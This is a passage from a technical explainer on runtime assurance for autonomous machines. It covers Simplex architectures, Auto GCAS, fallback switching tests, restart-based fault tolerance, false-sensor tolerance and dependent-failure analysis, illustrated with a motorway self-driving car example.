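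The monitor has to trigger the fallback some way inside the recoverable set, because switching takes time and triggering at the edge is too late. Suppose the car's monitor checks the situation every 0.1 seconds, and the fallback's brakes take hold 0.3 seconds after the monitor reacts. In the worst case, the car travels 12 m at 30 m/s before it starts to slow down. If the lorry was 75 m away at the start of that delay, 63 m remain for braking and the car hits it at 12 m/s (43 km/h).

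### Testing one more cycle

Sha's monitor checks the primary's commands in every cycle. The fallback takes over unless the system would stay safe if the primary acted for one more cycle and the fallback acted from then on.

With this test, the car stays in the recoverable set after every cycle, whatever the primary proposes, provided it starts there and the model used for the prediction is accurate. If a command passes the test, the car will still be in the set one cycle later. If the command fails, the fallback acts instead, and by definition it keeps the car in the set.

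Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to do the test. Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance, so the monitor only has to check whether the predicted state lies in it. This is quick while driving, but for a complicated machine the set may be impossible to calculate or come out much too small. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state until the machine reaches a state it can remain in, such as standing still. Simulation adapts more easily to changing surroundings, but its errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre.

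For the motorway car, let τ be the total delay of 0.4 seconds and a the acceleration that the primary commands during it. The car stops in time if its distance d from the lorry satisfies

d ≥ vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b).

If the primary holds the car at 30 m/s, the car covers 12 m during the delay and 75 m while braking, for a total of 87 m. But a faulty primary may accelerate the car until the switch acts. At 2 m/s², the car reaches 30.8 m/s, covers 12.2 m during the delay and needs 79.1 m to brake, for a total of about 91 m.

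The figure of 2 m/s² must be a limit of the car, not an observation of how the primary usually drives. If the motor can deliver 4 m/s² at this speed, the distance is about 95 m, unless the decision unit caps the acceleration. The fallback must also achieve 6 m/s², and it may not if a fault has affected its brakes, computer or sensors.

A monitor that receives the speed and distance but not the command has to use the worst-case distance of 91 m. A monitor that also receives the command can use the actual acceleration in the formula, which lets a primary controller that is already braking come closer before the fallback takes over.

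### What the designs take for granted

Three versions of Simplex use this test but rely on different things being correct.

| Design | What must be right before the start | What the system does while running |
|---|---|---|
| Classic Simplex | The fallback, its recoverable set and the decision unit | Tests whether the next state is recoverable |
| Black-Box Simplex | The decision unit, its model of the system and one safe backup plan | Checks a complete new backup plan in every cycle |
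| Neural Simplex | The same as in classic Simplex | Also retrains the primary after a takeover and returns control to it |

In classic Simplex, engineers must verify the fallback, which is hard. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) point out in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that many studies simply assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule. The motorway car's fallback is too complex for that assumption to hold.

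#### Black-Box Simplex

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) allows the fallback to be wrong. The primary proposes a command, and the fallback builds a backup plan that starts with that command. The decision unit simulates the plan. If the plan keeps the system safe and ends in a permanently safe state, the decision unit stores it and carries out its first command. Otherwise, it carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

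Suppose the motorway car is 89 m from the lorry. The plan "hold 30 m/s for one cycle, then brake" needs 87 m, so it passes. One cycle later the car is 86 m away, and a new plan of the same form fails because it also needs 87 m. The decision unit therefore continues with the stored plan, whose next step is to brake. Braking immediately needs only 84 m, so the car stops 2 m short of the lorry.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the primary and fallback controllers produce, as long as the decision unit starts with a safe plan and never accepts an unsafe one. If checking a plan takes too long, the decision unit abandons the check and uses the stored plan. A decision unit that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so they prove a second one, which shows that the primary controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable, if the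 fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and if the decision unit accepts that plan.

Tests of the design used simulated F-16 fighter jets flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks based on a drone collision-avoidance system that was designed mainly for two aircraft. The decision unit required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the avoidance networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
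|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The four-aircraft result is also a success, although the aircraft came closer together. The networks alone had sent them on wide detours, while Black-Box Simplex intervened only as much as the limit required. In another simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle. The decision unit rejected the proposed plan 10 times, and all the robots arrived without coming closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7.

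These margins are so thin because the simulated aircraft behaved exactly as the decision unit's model predicted. Computing time is also a concern. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, but it would run less than four times faster if the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another. It could then simulate only about seven seconds of each aircraft's flight in the two seconds between decisions, so a real system would need faster computers or shorter plans.

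For the motorway car, Black-Box Simplex requires proof that the check is correct rather than proof that the fallback always plans safely. The check can reject a bad plan from the fallback, but if the lorry is missing from the model of the road, the check simulates an empty lane and passes even plans that would hit the lorry.

#### Neural Simplex

Phan and colleagues keep the verified fallback and try to improve the primary controller. While the fallback is in control, the primary continues to propose commands, which the machine doesn't carry out. Their method simulates the result of each command and, in training, heavily penalises those that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set.

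One experiment used fallback takeovers to retrain the primary controller of a simulated rover, which had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 trips, which gave the primary about 71,000 training updates. The original and retrained versions then ran without a fallback from the same 1,000 starting points. The number of trips that would have triggered a takeover fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The improvement was not steady. After 20,000 and 50,000 updates, more trips ran out of time than before retraining.

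For the artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained primary. It left the recoverable set in all 1,000 test runs, and after 61 updates it did so in none. By the same reasoning as in the test-fleet example, zero in 1,000 is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, so the retrained primary still needs its fallback. The rover's obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing, which makes its result a weak guide to unfamiliar roads. If every car retrained its own network on the road, each network's error rate would soon have to be measured separately.

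#### Giving control back

In the original Simplex work, the primary stayed off after a takeover until a person re-enabled it. If control returns automatically, the condition for returning it must be stricter than the condition for taking it away, or the two controllers may alternate rapidly. When the rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The primary regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

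In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) treat the return to the learned controller as a planning problem for a self-driving car. The system simulates possible futures under each controller and scores them, subtracting a penalty for frequent switching. They apply this penalty only to the return, because discouraging a takeover by the fallback could compromise safety. Their takeover rule weighs speed against collision risk, using a neural network's estimates of both. This rule can't guarantee safety by itself, and they expect designers of real systems to add a verified switching condition.

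Under the hypothesis for the motorway car, a faulty primary stays passivated until the car has stopped. This is sensible after a chip failure, since a broken chip may produce a few good paths and then another dangerous one. But it also means that every needless takeover leaves a car standing on or beside a motorway.

### Auto GCAS, a fallback in service

F-16 fighter jets have carried a fallback of this kind since autumn 2014. In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the primary controller is a human pilot. The fallback's recovery maneuver is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began this maneuver immediately, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. It starts the maneuver when the path comes within a buffer of the terrain, and returns control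 to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor, flying nearby, called on the radio for the student to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

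This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the primary had actually stopped working and the fallback had only seconds to act. One rescue can't establish a failure rate, though. Hobbs and colleagues put the system's reliability at 98% and report that this figure increased test pilots' trust. That may be enough for a system that backs up a pilot who nearly always avoids the ground. But the motorway car has no attentive person, and its target is one failure in 10⁸ hours.

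Auto GCAS also has an easier task than the car's fallback. Hills don't move, engineers can map them in advance, and there is usually empty air above them. A single fixed manoeuvre is therefore enough, and engineers could verify it before the aircraft flew with it. In traffic, the right response may be to brake, change lanes, or do one after the other, depending on what is behind and beside the car.

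The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions only third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. For example, the system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a system it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

### Missed alarms and needless takeovers

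A monitor can fail to react to a real danger (a missed alarm) or react when there is none (a false alarm). Making it more sensitive usually reduces missed alarms but increases false ones.

False alarms could have ended the Auto GCAS project. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In 1995, researchers tested how late the system should act by having pilots dive towards the ground and start an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the developers concluded that a takeover is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have reacted. For low flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen at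 the slightest sign of a person because a false alarm causes a delay of only a few seconds.

The motorway car needs a buffer too, because its monitor may overestimate the distance to an obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that a healthy primary approaches a stationary queue at 30 m/s and brakes steadily at 4 m/s² to stop 5 m behind the last car. The monitor uses the worst-case formula, which allows for the primary accelerating at any moment. The fallback never interferes if the extra buffer is 3 m, but with a buffer of 4 m it takes over at about 11 m/s, 20 m from the queue, and turns an ordinary stop into an emergency one although nothing is wrong.

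The monitor can avoid this by testing the braking command that the primary has sent. The 4 m buffer then causes no takeover, as long as the car keeps following the last approved command until the fallback's brakes take effect. Better information about what the primary will do next allows a larger buffer without extra false alarms.

The fallback also takes over needlessly when engineers calculate the recoverable set too cautiously. Exact calculation is generally impossible for machines that combine continuous motion with switching logic, so verification tools overestimate where the fallback might take the machine. Some recoverable states therefore fail the proof and are left out of the set. Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small proven set and enlarge it during operation. When the primary controller's proposed action would take the machine outside the set, a program tries to prove that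 the fallback could recover from the new states too. If the proof succeeds, the program adds those states permanently.

The tests used a simulated racing car on models of two Formula 1 tracks. Proving more states at once reduced the number of proofs needed but led to more interventions by the fallback. In one series of runs of 15,000 control cycles each, small extensions required 2,945 successful proofs and left 123 interventions. Extensions four times as wide in each dimension required only 803 proofs but left 268 interventions, because larger regions are more likely to contain a state that fails.

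On a desktop computer, the ordinary switching test took about 10 milliseconds, short enough for the motorway car's cycle. A new proof took up to a second, during which the motorway car would travel 30 m. The simulated car could change speed instantly, so a realistic model would probably take longer to analyse. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest that a system without enough computing power should hand control to the fallback and finish the proof later.

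On a motorway, a missed alarm can kill the people in the car, while a false alarm may expose them to a collision from behind. Designers need to estimate both risks before choosing a buffer. They also need the probability of a missed alarm to calculate the total risk.

### Replacing the primary

If the test holds for any primary, a manufacturer should be able to install a new learned controller without repeating the safety argument. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main benefits of the approach. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) examines when the claim is true if the monitor can't observe the state exactly. The preprint is a draft (version 0.5) and contains proofs but no experiments.

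Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of wrongly approving any given unsafe command, and the primary keeps proposing different unsafe commands until one passes. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. The primary doesn't have to be malicious, because many planners try another option after a rejection. A new primary that makes more attempts would therefore weaken the protection even though the monitor is unchanged.

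As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor first determine the whole set of commands that it will accept. If the set contains no unsafe command, it doesn't matter which one the primary picks or how often it tries. To build the set, the monitor keeps track of all the states the car might be in, given its measurements, and accepts only commands that are safe in every one of them. For any primary, the probability of a safety violation is then at most

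Γ + Σε + η,

where Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the tracked range, Σε adds up the chances of error in calculating the accepted set at each step, and η is the risk left over from the design-time proof of the fallback. If the calculation involves no randomness and is correct, the middle term is zero. The primary must also have no way to reach the brakes and steering except through the monitor's check.

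These conditions are hard to meet in a car. Γ has to hold for every possible primary, so measuring the monitor's accuracy while one version drives isn't enough. A new version may follow other cars more closely or use different lanes, which changes what the monitor's sensors detect. η has to cover even a primary so poor that the fallback takes over constantly. If each emergency stop risks a rear-end collision, a worse primary makes the car less safe unless the designers allowed for that many stops.

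The second theorem concerns two situations that look alike but call for different decisions, such as a bridge over the road and an overturned lorry on it. Let α be the chance that the monitor approves driving on when the object is a lorry, and β the chance that it refuses when the object is a bridge. Let δ measure how well the observations separate the two cases, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart. Wan and colleagues show that

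α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the bridges and lorries look identical and the car must pass under 99% of bridges without intervention, the monitor will also approve driving into at least 99% of such lorries. With δ at 0.9, it could still miss 9% of them. The theorem applies to any way of processing the same observations, so a more sophisticated monitor doesn't help, but an additional sensor that distinguishes bridges from lorries does.

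The car can also choose a command that is safe in both cases. Suppose its sensors can reliably distinguish a bridge from a lorry only within 60 m. By the worst-case formula above, the car can stop within that distance from speeds up to about 85 km/h, so it would have to slow to that speed before every bridge it can't yet identify.

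## Faults that strike the fallback as well

The switching test keeps the motorway car safe whatever the primary does, but only while the fallback is running, the brakes work as expected and the measurements are correct. Sha's original Simplex covers only faults in the complex controller, so it doesn't protect any of these conditions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an operating system fault that crashes the fallback or the decision unit. The machine is then unprotected, even if engineers have proved the fallback's code correct.

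If the motorway car's designers count a misreading by the primary controller as an event, they have to plan for one further fault, whether in the computer, the sensors or the car itself.

### When the computer stops

Many early Simplex designs ran the primary, the fallback and the decision unit on the same processor and operating system. System-Level Simplex (2009) moves the fallback and the decision unit to separate hardware, so they keep running if the primary's computer crashes. Two cores on one chip are usually not separate enough. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues explain in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) that a faulty core with high privileges can upset the power and clock settings of the whole chip. Full isolation therefore requires two boards, which fits Kopetz's rule that a chip is a single fault containment region.

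Jagtap and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy that needs only one processor. If the software stops working, the whole computer restarts and reloads all its software from read-only storage. This clears a frozen operating system or a program that never released a shared resource. But nothing controls the machine during the restart. The actuators hold the last command they received, so every command has to be safe even if a restart follows it.

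Each control cycle runs as follows.

1. The primary proposes a command and the decision unit tests it.
2. At the end of the cycle, the fallback calculates its own command from new sensor readings.
3. A small verified program checks a time stamp to confirm that the decision unit ran in this cycle. If so, the program sends the chosen command to the actuators and resets a hardware timer, the watchdog.
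4. If the program doesn't reset the watchdog in time, the watchdog restarts the computer.

Let τc be the length of a cycle and τr the length of a restart. The primary's command passes the test only if the machine

- will be in the recoverable set after τc, in case all goes well,
- will also be in the recoverable set after τc + τr, in case the computer restarts, and
- will stay in the safe set throughout.

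The fallback's own commands must meet the same conditions, so the recoverable set is smaller than it would be with a separate computer. The set shrinks further as the restart takes longer, and a slow computer may have no recoverable set.

In the motorway car, a restart of 0.25 seconds at 30 m/s would add 7.5 m to the 87 m the car needs to stop before the lorry. If the lorry first becomes visible at 160 m, the car could still stop in time after a restart of up to about 2.4 seconds. Steering sets a tighter limit. If the computer stops just as a bend with a radius of 1,000 m begins, and the car continues straight, then within 1.5 seconds it drifts 1 m sideways, roughly the free space beside a car in a motorway lane.

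#### The pendulum and the helicopter

Jagtap and colleagues tested the design on a commercial processor with a 50-millisecond cycle. The manufacturer's start-up procedure took seconds, mostly to prepare parts of the chip that the controller didn't need. Skipping those steps cut the restart to less than 250 milliseconds.

The processor controlled a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. The processor also controlled a real two-fan bench-top model of a helicopter, which must not hit the surface below.

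The tests covered seven kinds of fault. Three affected only the primary, for example by making it send the maximum voltage in the wrong direction. In these cases the fallback took over without a restart. The other four affected the shared computer: a task that ran too long, a task that kept the serial port locked, a frozen operating system and a reboot. The computer restarted each time and the machine stayed safe. According to the paper, a Simplex design on a single shared computer would tolerate only the first three, while a design with a second board would tolerate all seven.

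These tests show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would fail. Applying it to a car would be much harder. The helicopter's state has six variables, and calculating its recoverable set took four hours on a laptop even with a simplified linear model. The pendulum method handles more realistic, nonlinear models, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

#### Restarting before the deadline

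Abdi and colleagues have each critical task record its finish time in memory that survives a restart. After a restart, a small program reads these records and repeats any task that was interrupted. They look for schedules in which the restart and all the repeated work finish before the next command is due, so that the machine is unaffected.

Repeating work after a restart can overload the processor. In one example, three tasks need 1, 2 and 4 units of computing time and recur every 3, 8 and 22 units. Normally they all finish on time. If the computer restarts just before time 10, all three tasks have to start again, and the longest one misses its deadline at 22, even though the example assumes that the restart itself takes no time.

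#### What a restart cannot repair

Both restart designs assume that a fault can stop the output of the fallback and the decision unit but can't alter it. If a faulty program overwrites the fallback's stored speed, the fallback sends a wrong command on time and the watchdog doesn't react. Jagtap and colleagues also assume that the hardware is reliable and that the computer doesn't crash again before the fallback can act.

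A Heisenbug will usually satisfy that last assumption, since the timing differs after a restart. A Bohrbug, such as the crash at a closing speed of zero, may violate it because its trigger can still be present.

The motorway car's fallback already has its own computer, so a restart would add a further layer of protection. If the primary misreads the lorry after the fallback has crashed, the car follows its stored stopping path. A fallback that restarted in 0.25 seconds could replace this path with a better one within 7.5 m, but it would also need time to rebuild its picture of the road.

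### When the machine changes

The monitor in the motorway car triggers the fallback 87 m from the lorry because the car can stop in that distance if its brakes deliver 6 m/s². Suppose a fault has halved this to 3 m/s². The car then needs 162 m to stop. It still covers 12 m at 30 m/s before the brakes take hold, which leaves 75 m for braking, so it hits the lorry at √(30² − 2 × 3 × 75), or about 21 m/s (76 km/h).

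The monitor and fallback software worked as designed, but the design assumed better brakes. If the system had detected the fault, the monitor could have switched to the fallback at 162 m or limited the speed in advance. With the weak brakes, the car can stop within 87 m only from about 78 km/h or less. But a car can cruise for a long time without braking hard, so the fault may go undetected until an emergency.

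#### RSimplex

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, extend Simplex to software and physical failures that occur at the same time. They describe the machine by the equation

ẋ = Ax + Bu + f(x, t),

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the command. A and B come from the engineers' model, and f stands for everything the model leaves out. In a healthy machine f is small, and a physical fault makes it larger.

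An uncertainty monitor estimates f by comparing the machine's motion with the motion the model predicts. The prediction uses the command the machine received, so a bad command changes both the prediction and the motion, and the difference between them stays small. For example, the estimate remains low if the primary sends random commands to an undamaged aircraft, but rises if part of the aircraft breaks, whatever the primary is doing. A filter removes rapid fluctuations from the estimate.

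The fallback takes over if the estimate exceeds the largest value a healthy machine could produce, or if the state is about to leave a safety envelope. The envelope rule, which comes from Simplex, catches bad commands. The estimate can catch damage earlier, before the machine has moved far off course.

Once in control, the fallback subtracts the estimated disturbance from its normal command. If damage pushes the nose of an aircraft up, the fallback adds a matching push down. Wang and colleagues prove that the damaged machine then stays within a distance ε of the path that an ideal, undamaged machine would follow, so they shrink the ideal machine's recoverable set by ε on every side to get the safety envelope. If the possible faults are too severe, ε becomes so large that no envelope is left. Engineers can cover more states by preparing several fallbacks with different envelopes and using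 one whose envelope contains the current state.

The main tests simulated the pitching motion of an aircraft. In 5,000 runs with a physical fault at varying times, the monitor detected the fault within 0.2 seconds 99.9% of the time. In another run, a software fault made the primary send random commands from 0.25 seconds on. The fallback took over at 0.56 seconds, when the aircraft reached the edge of the envelope. Physical faults followed at 1 and 2 seconds, and the fallback still returned the aircraft to steady flight.

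The monitor missed one physical fault that made the disturbance oscillate faster than the filter could follow. The envelope rule can still catch such a fault, but only after the aircraft has drifted to the edge of the envelope, and recovery then takes longer.

The safety proof depends on several assumptions.

- Only the primary has software faults.
- Engineers know an upper bound on f for every fault that might occur.
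- Physical faults don't follow one another too quickly.
- The sensors and actuators work.

The last assumption excludes the car's weak brakes. Their effect depends on how hard the fallback brakes, so it doesn't fit the term f(x, t), which depends only on the state and the time. More fundamentally, no calculation can restore the lost braking force. RSimplex is better suited to a dragging wheel that pulls the car to one side, because the steering can counteract the pull.

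#### Finding the faulty actuator

When an actuator fails, the controller often needs to know which one. *Model-Free Neural Fault Detection and Isolation for Safe Control* (Garg, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) considers a small drone with four motors, one of which stops without warning. A neural network receives the drone's commands and its measured position and rotation over the last 100 steps, and estimates whether each motor is working. If the network detects a failed motor, the drone switches to a controller for flying without it.

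A control barrier function limits the commands both before and after the switch. This function of the drone's state is positive where the drone is safe and negative where it is unsafe. Of the commands that keep the function's value from falling too fast, the controller picks the one closest to the desired command.

In simulation, the network was about as accurate as detectors that compare the drone with a mathematical model. When the researchers changed properties of the drone such as its inertia by more than 40%, the model-based detector became much less accurate, while the network's accuracy barely changed. In a complete run, the second motor failed after one second and the drone stayed at a safe height.

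The barrier functions are also neural networks. The safety theorem requires the barrier condition to hold in every state, but training checks it only at sampled ones. The experiments covered only the complete failure of one motor at a time, so they don't show whether the network would recognise a motor or brake working at half strength.

#### The underwater vehicle

*Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) studies partial faults in a simulated underwater vehicle with six thrusters, four for horizontal and two for vertical movement. Once a second, a neural network estimates from the thrusters' commands and speeds which thruster has weakened and by how much. If a horizontal thruster has lost up to half its strength, the vehicle weakens the matching thruster on the other side to stay on course. If the loss is greater, the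 vehicle switches both off.

Acting on a wrong diagnosis could make things worse, so the vehicle checks each diagnosis first. It measures how closely the current readings resemble earlier examples with the same diagnosis, and how well other diagnoses would fit. If the result is poor, the vehicle ignores the diagnosis and continues as if it had no fault.

The paper gives a recall of 84.05% for the network alone and 98.37% with the check, but these figures don't seem to measure the same thing. They agree with the paper's other results if the second means that the check passed 98.37% of the correct diagnoses. On that reading, about 16% of all diagnoses were wrong, compared with about 5.5% of those that passed. This is still a substantial improvement, though the check rejected about one diagnosis in eight.

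The vehicle failed to complete its route in 27 of 60 runs without thruster adjustment and in 6 of 60 with it. All six of the latter failures involved a rear thruster that had dropped to 41% of its strength. The network had identified the faulty thruster, but the vehicle could not complete the route in time with both rear thrusters off.

The adjustment came an average of 2.4 seconds after the fault. That was fast enough for the underwater vehicle in most runs, but a car at 30 m/s would travel 73 m in that time, almost its full braking distance with healthy brakes. A car therefore has to detect weak brakes during ordinary driving, before an emergency. Stojcsics and colleagues also tested thruster faults without a bad primary controller, so the results don't show how the vehicle would cope with both at once.

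### When the sensors mislead both

Suppose the lorry is 80 m ahead but the radar reports 120 m. Because 120 m is more than the 87 m the car needs, the monitor approves the primary's path. A fallback that uses the same radar would also brake too late. Restart designs and RSimplex do not protect against this fault, since both assume that the sensor readings are correct.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) works out which measurements a monitor needs if some may be false. The paper concerns mobile phone networks, where an attacker might control some of the handsets that report measurements. Its mathematics allows the false channels to report any values, so it also applies to sensors that fail arbitrarily.

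Suppose that up to q measurement channels may be false. The monitor should leave the primary in control while the machine is well inside the recoverable set, and switch to the fallback once it isn't. Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise or switching delay, such a monitor can guarantee safety only if the state remains observable after any 2q channels are removed, meaning that the monitor could work out the state from the remaining measurements over time.

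With one false channel, q is 1, so the state must remain observable after any two channels are removed. Three distance sensors meet this condition. If two report 80 m and one reports 120 m, the monitor can determine that the lorry is 80 m away. If there are only two sensors and they disagree, it can't determine which is wrong. Kopetz's requirement of 2k + 1 units for a majority vote also gives three when k is 1.

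The proof that 2q is necessary generalises the two-sensor case. If the remaining channels don't determine the state, a safe situation and a dangerous one can differ only in the 2q removed channels. In the dangerous situation, q of these channels are false and show what they would show in the safe one, while the other q are correct. The monitor would receive the same readings in the safe situation if the other q channels were false instead. More computing power wouldn't help it tell the two situations apart, just as it doesn't help distinguish a bridge from a lorry when they look identical.

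The condition is more useful than a simple count of sensors when the sensors measure different things. Suppose the car has two distance sensors and one that measures only the closing speed. Without the distance sensors, the monitor can determine how fast the gap is shrinking but not how large it is. The car therefore can't tolerate one false sensor, even though it has three.

A second theorem relaxes the requirement so that the monitor only has to be able to work out the quantities that determine whether the machine is safe, rather than the whole state. To stop behind the lorry, the car needs the distance and the closing speed, but not the lorry's sideways position within the lane. In Al-Eryani's model network of six radio cells, the monitor could tolerate one false channel if it had to work out the load in every cell, two if it only had to detect an overload in one particular cell, and three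 if it only had to work out the total load.

If any of the ordinary sensors could give false readings, the trusted ones must be enough to determine these quantities on their own. The car would then need at least one distance measurement that its designers can justify trusting completely.

Real sensors are noisy, so a car must still meet the condition to have the guarantee, but meeting it is no longer sufficient evidence. A monitor can do without the condition by always assuming the most dangerous state that fits the readings, for example by using the shorter of two distances. But then a single sensor that reports too short a distance could bring the car to an emergency stop on an empty road.

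The designers also have to choose q realistically. If low sun can blind three cameras at once, q is at least 3, and the car would need seven distance channels to outvote them.

### Which combinations each design tolerates

None of these designs covers all three kinds of fault, and combining two of them doesn't necessarily combine their guarantees. The restart design, for example, uses a model of the machine to check that a held command will stay safe for a whole restart. If damage has changed the machine, that check may be wrong, and a robust fallback on the same computer can't compensate until the restart is over. Anyone who combines two designs therefore needs a new safety argument for the combination.

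| Design | Bad primary and a computer or operating system fault | Bad primary and a physical fault | Bad primary and a false sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Simplex on one computer | No | No | No |
| Simplex with a separate computer for the fallback | Yes, if the fault is in the primary's computer | No | No |
| Full restart (Jagtap and colleagues) | Yes, if the fault only silences the software and the restart is fast enough | No | No |
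| Restart before the deadline (Abdi and colleagues) | Yes, if the fault only silences the software and the repeated tasks finish on time | No | No |
| RSimplex (Wang and colleagues) | No | Yes, within known bounds, but not for actuator faults | No |
| Learned detector for a drone (Garg and colleagues) | No | One dead motor in simulation, not tested with a bad primary | No |
| Learned detector for an underwater vehicle (Stojcsics and colleagues) | No | One weakened thruster in most simulated runs, not tested with a bad primary | No |
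| Monitor that meets the 2q condition (Al-Eryani) | No | No | Yes, for up to q false channels and without noise or delay |

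## Showing that the backup path is independent

The motorway car relies on the monitor to recognise the lorry when the primary doesn't, so its designers have to show that the two rarely fail together. Running them on separate hardware isn't enough, because both may still use the same map, have been trained on the same images or face the same glare from a low sun.

ISO 26262 calls the search for such links dependent-failure analysis, and distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a common-cause failure, one event directly affects both parts. In a cascading failure, the failure of one part disables the other. The standard defines "freedom from interference" as the absence of cascading failures, and "independence" as the absence of both kinds. A supplier who has shown only that the primary can't interfere with the monitor therefore hasn't shown that the two are independent.

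Malformed messages and errors in a shared map need different remedies. The message checks that Kopetz requires can stop a malformed message from the primary before it crashes the monitor. They cannot catch an error in a map that both use, because every message is still correctly formed. Giving the monitor its own map would remove the shared error but would not protect the monitor from malformed messages.

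### What the two paths share

The examples below are hypothetical.

| Shared item | How it could affect the primary and the monitor together | What the designers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A voltage surge from the charging circuit damages both computers | Use separate batteries and converters |
| Clock | Both take the time from one receiver. At 30 m/s, an error of half a second misplaces a stationary obstacle by 15 m | Use two clocks that check each other |
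| Chip | Both computers use the same type of processor, which has a design flaw | Use different types |
| Sensors | Both use the same camera, and dirt covers its lens | Give the monitor its own sensors |
| Map | An error in the map leads both to expect a bridge where the lorry is | Forbid the monitor to dismiss an obstacle because of the map |
| Training data | One company labelled the pictures for both and marked overturned lorries as bridges | Collect and label the data separately |
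| Requirements | Both teams received the instruction to ignore stationary objects that look like bridges | Have separate teams derive the requirements |
| Suppliers | Both use the same object-recognition library | Buy or write a second one |
| Updates | One update installs the same bug in both | Update them at different times |
| Operators | A mechanic aligns both sets of sensors with one crooked target. An error of 1° moves the lorry 1.7 m sideways at 100 m | Compare the sensors with each other after every service |
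| Surroundings | Low sun, spray, heat or vibration disturbs both | Choose sensors with different weaknesses and test them in the same conditions |

Engineers can find the first few items on a wiring diagram, but no diagram shows shared training data or requirements. If the main controller and the backup are both learned models, sharing these may matter more than sharing a power supply.

### A dependent-failure analysis of the motorway car

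For the lorry, the analysis could go as follows.

1. **Name the dangerous combination.** The car hits the lorry if the primary proposes to drive on and the monitor approves. If both fall silent, the car follows its stored stopping path, so that combination is less urgent.
2. **Trace both outputs back to their origins.** The primary's path comes from a network that uses a camera and a map, and engineers trained the network on labelled pictures. The monitor's verdict comes from a lidar and the same map. The map is on both lists.
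3. **Work out what each shared item could do.** If the map wrongly shows a bridge at this point, the primary accepts the lorry as the bridge. The monitor detects something solid but discards it for the same reason.
4. **Look for ways a fault could spread.** The primary sends the monitor a path in every cycle. The engineers ask what happens if this path contains a million points, or a distance that isn't a number.
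5. **Remove the link, detect its effects or justify keeping it.** The designers stop the monitor from using the map to dismiss obstacles. The car will now brake for some real bridges, so the change has a price.
6. **Test the result.** Engineers load a wrong map in simulation, send malformed paths and turn a sensor by one degree.
7. **Repeat the analysis after every change.** If someone later improves the monitor by training it on the primary's recordings, that creates a link that didn't exist before.

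The method finds only the links that somebody thinks of. Two networks trained on separate data may both have learned to assume that a lorry has its wheels on the road, and no shared item on the list would reveal this. So the designers also need to know whether parts built by different people in different ways tend to fail independently.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and a computer chooses among their outputs by vote. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

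Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same requirements. The program reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each received 15 worked examples, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program.

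The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave a wrong result on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 cases of two or more programs failing together, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Every shared fault found in the first analysis involved both universities, so these faults didn't come from classmates thinking alike.

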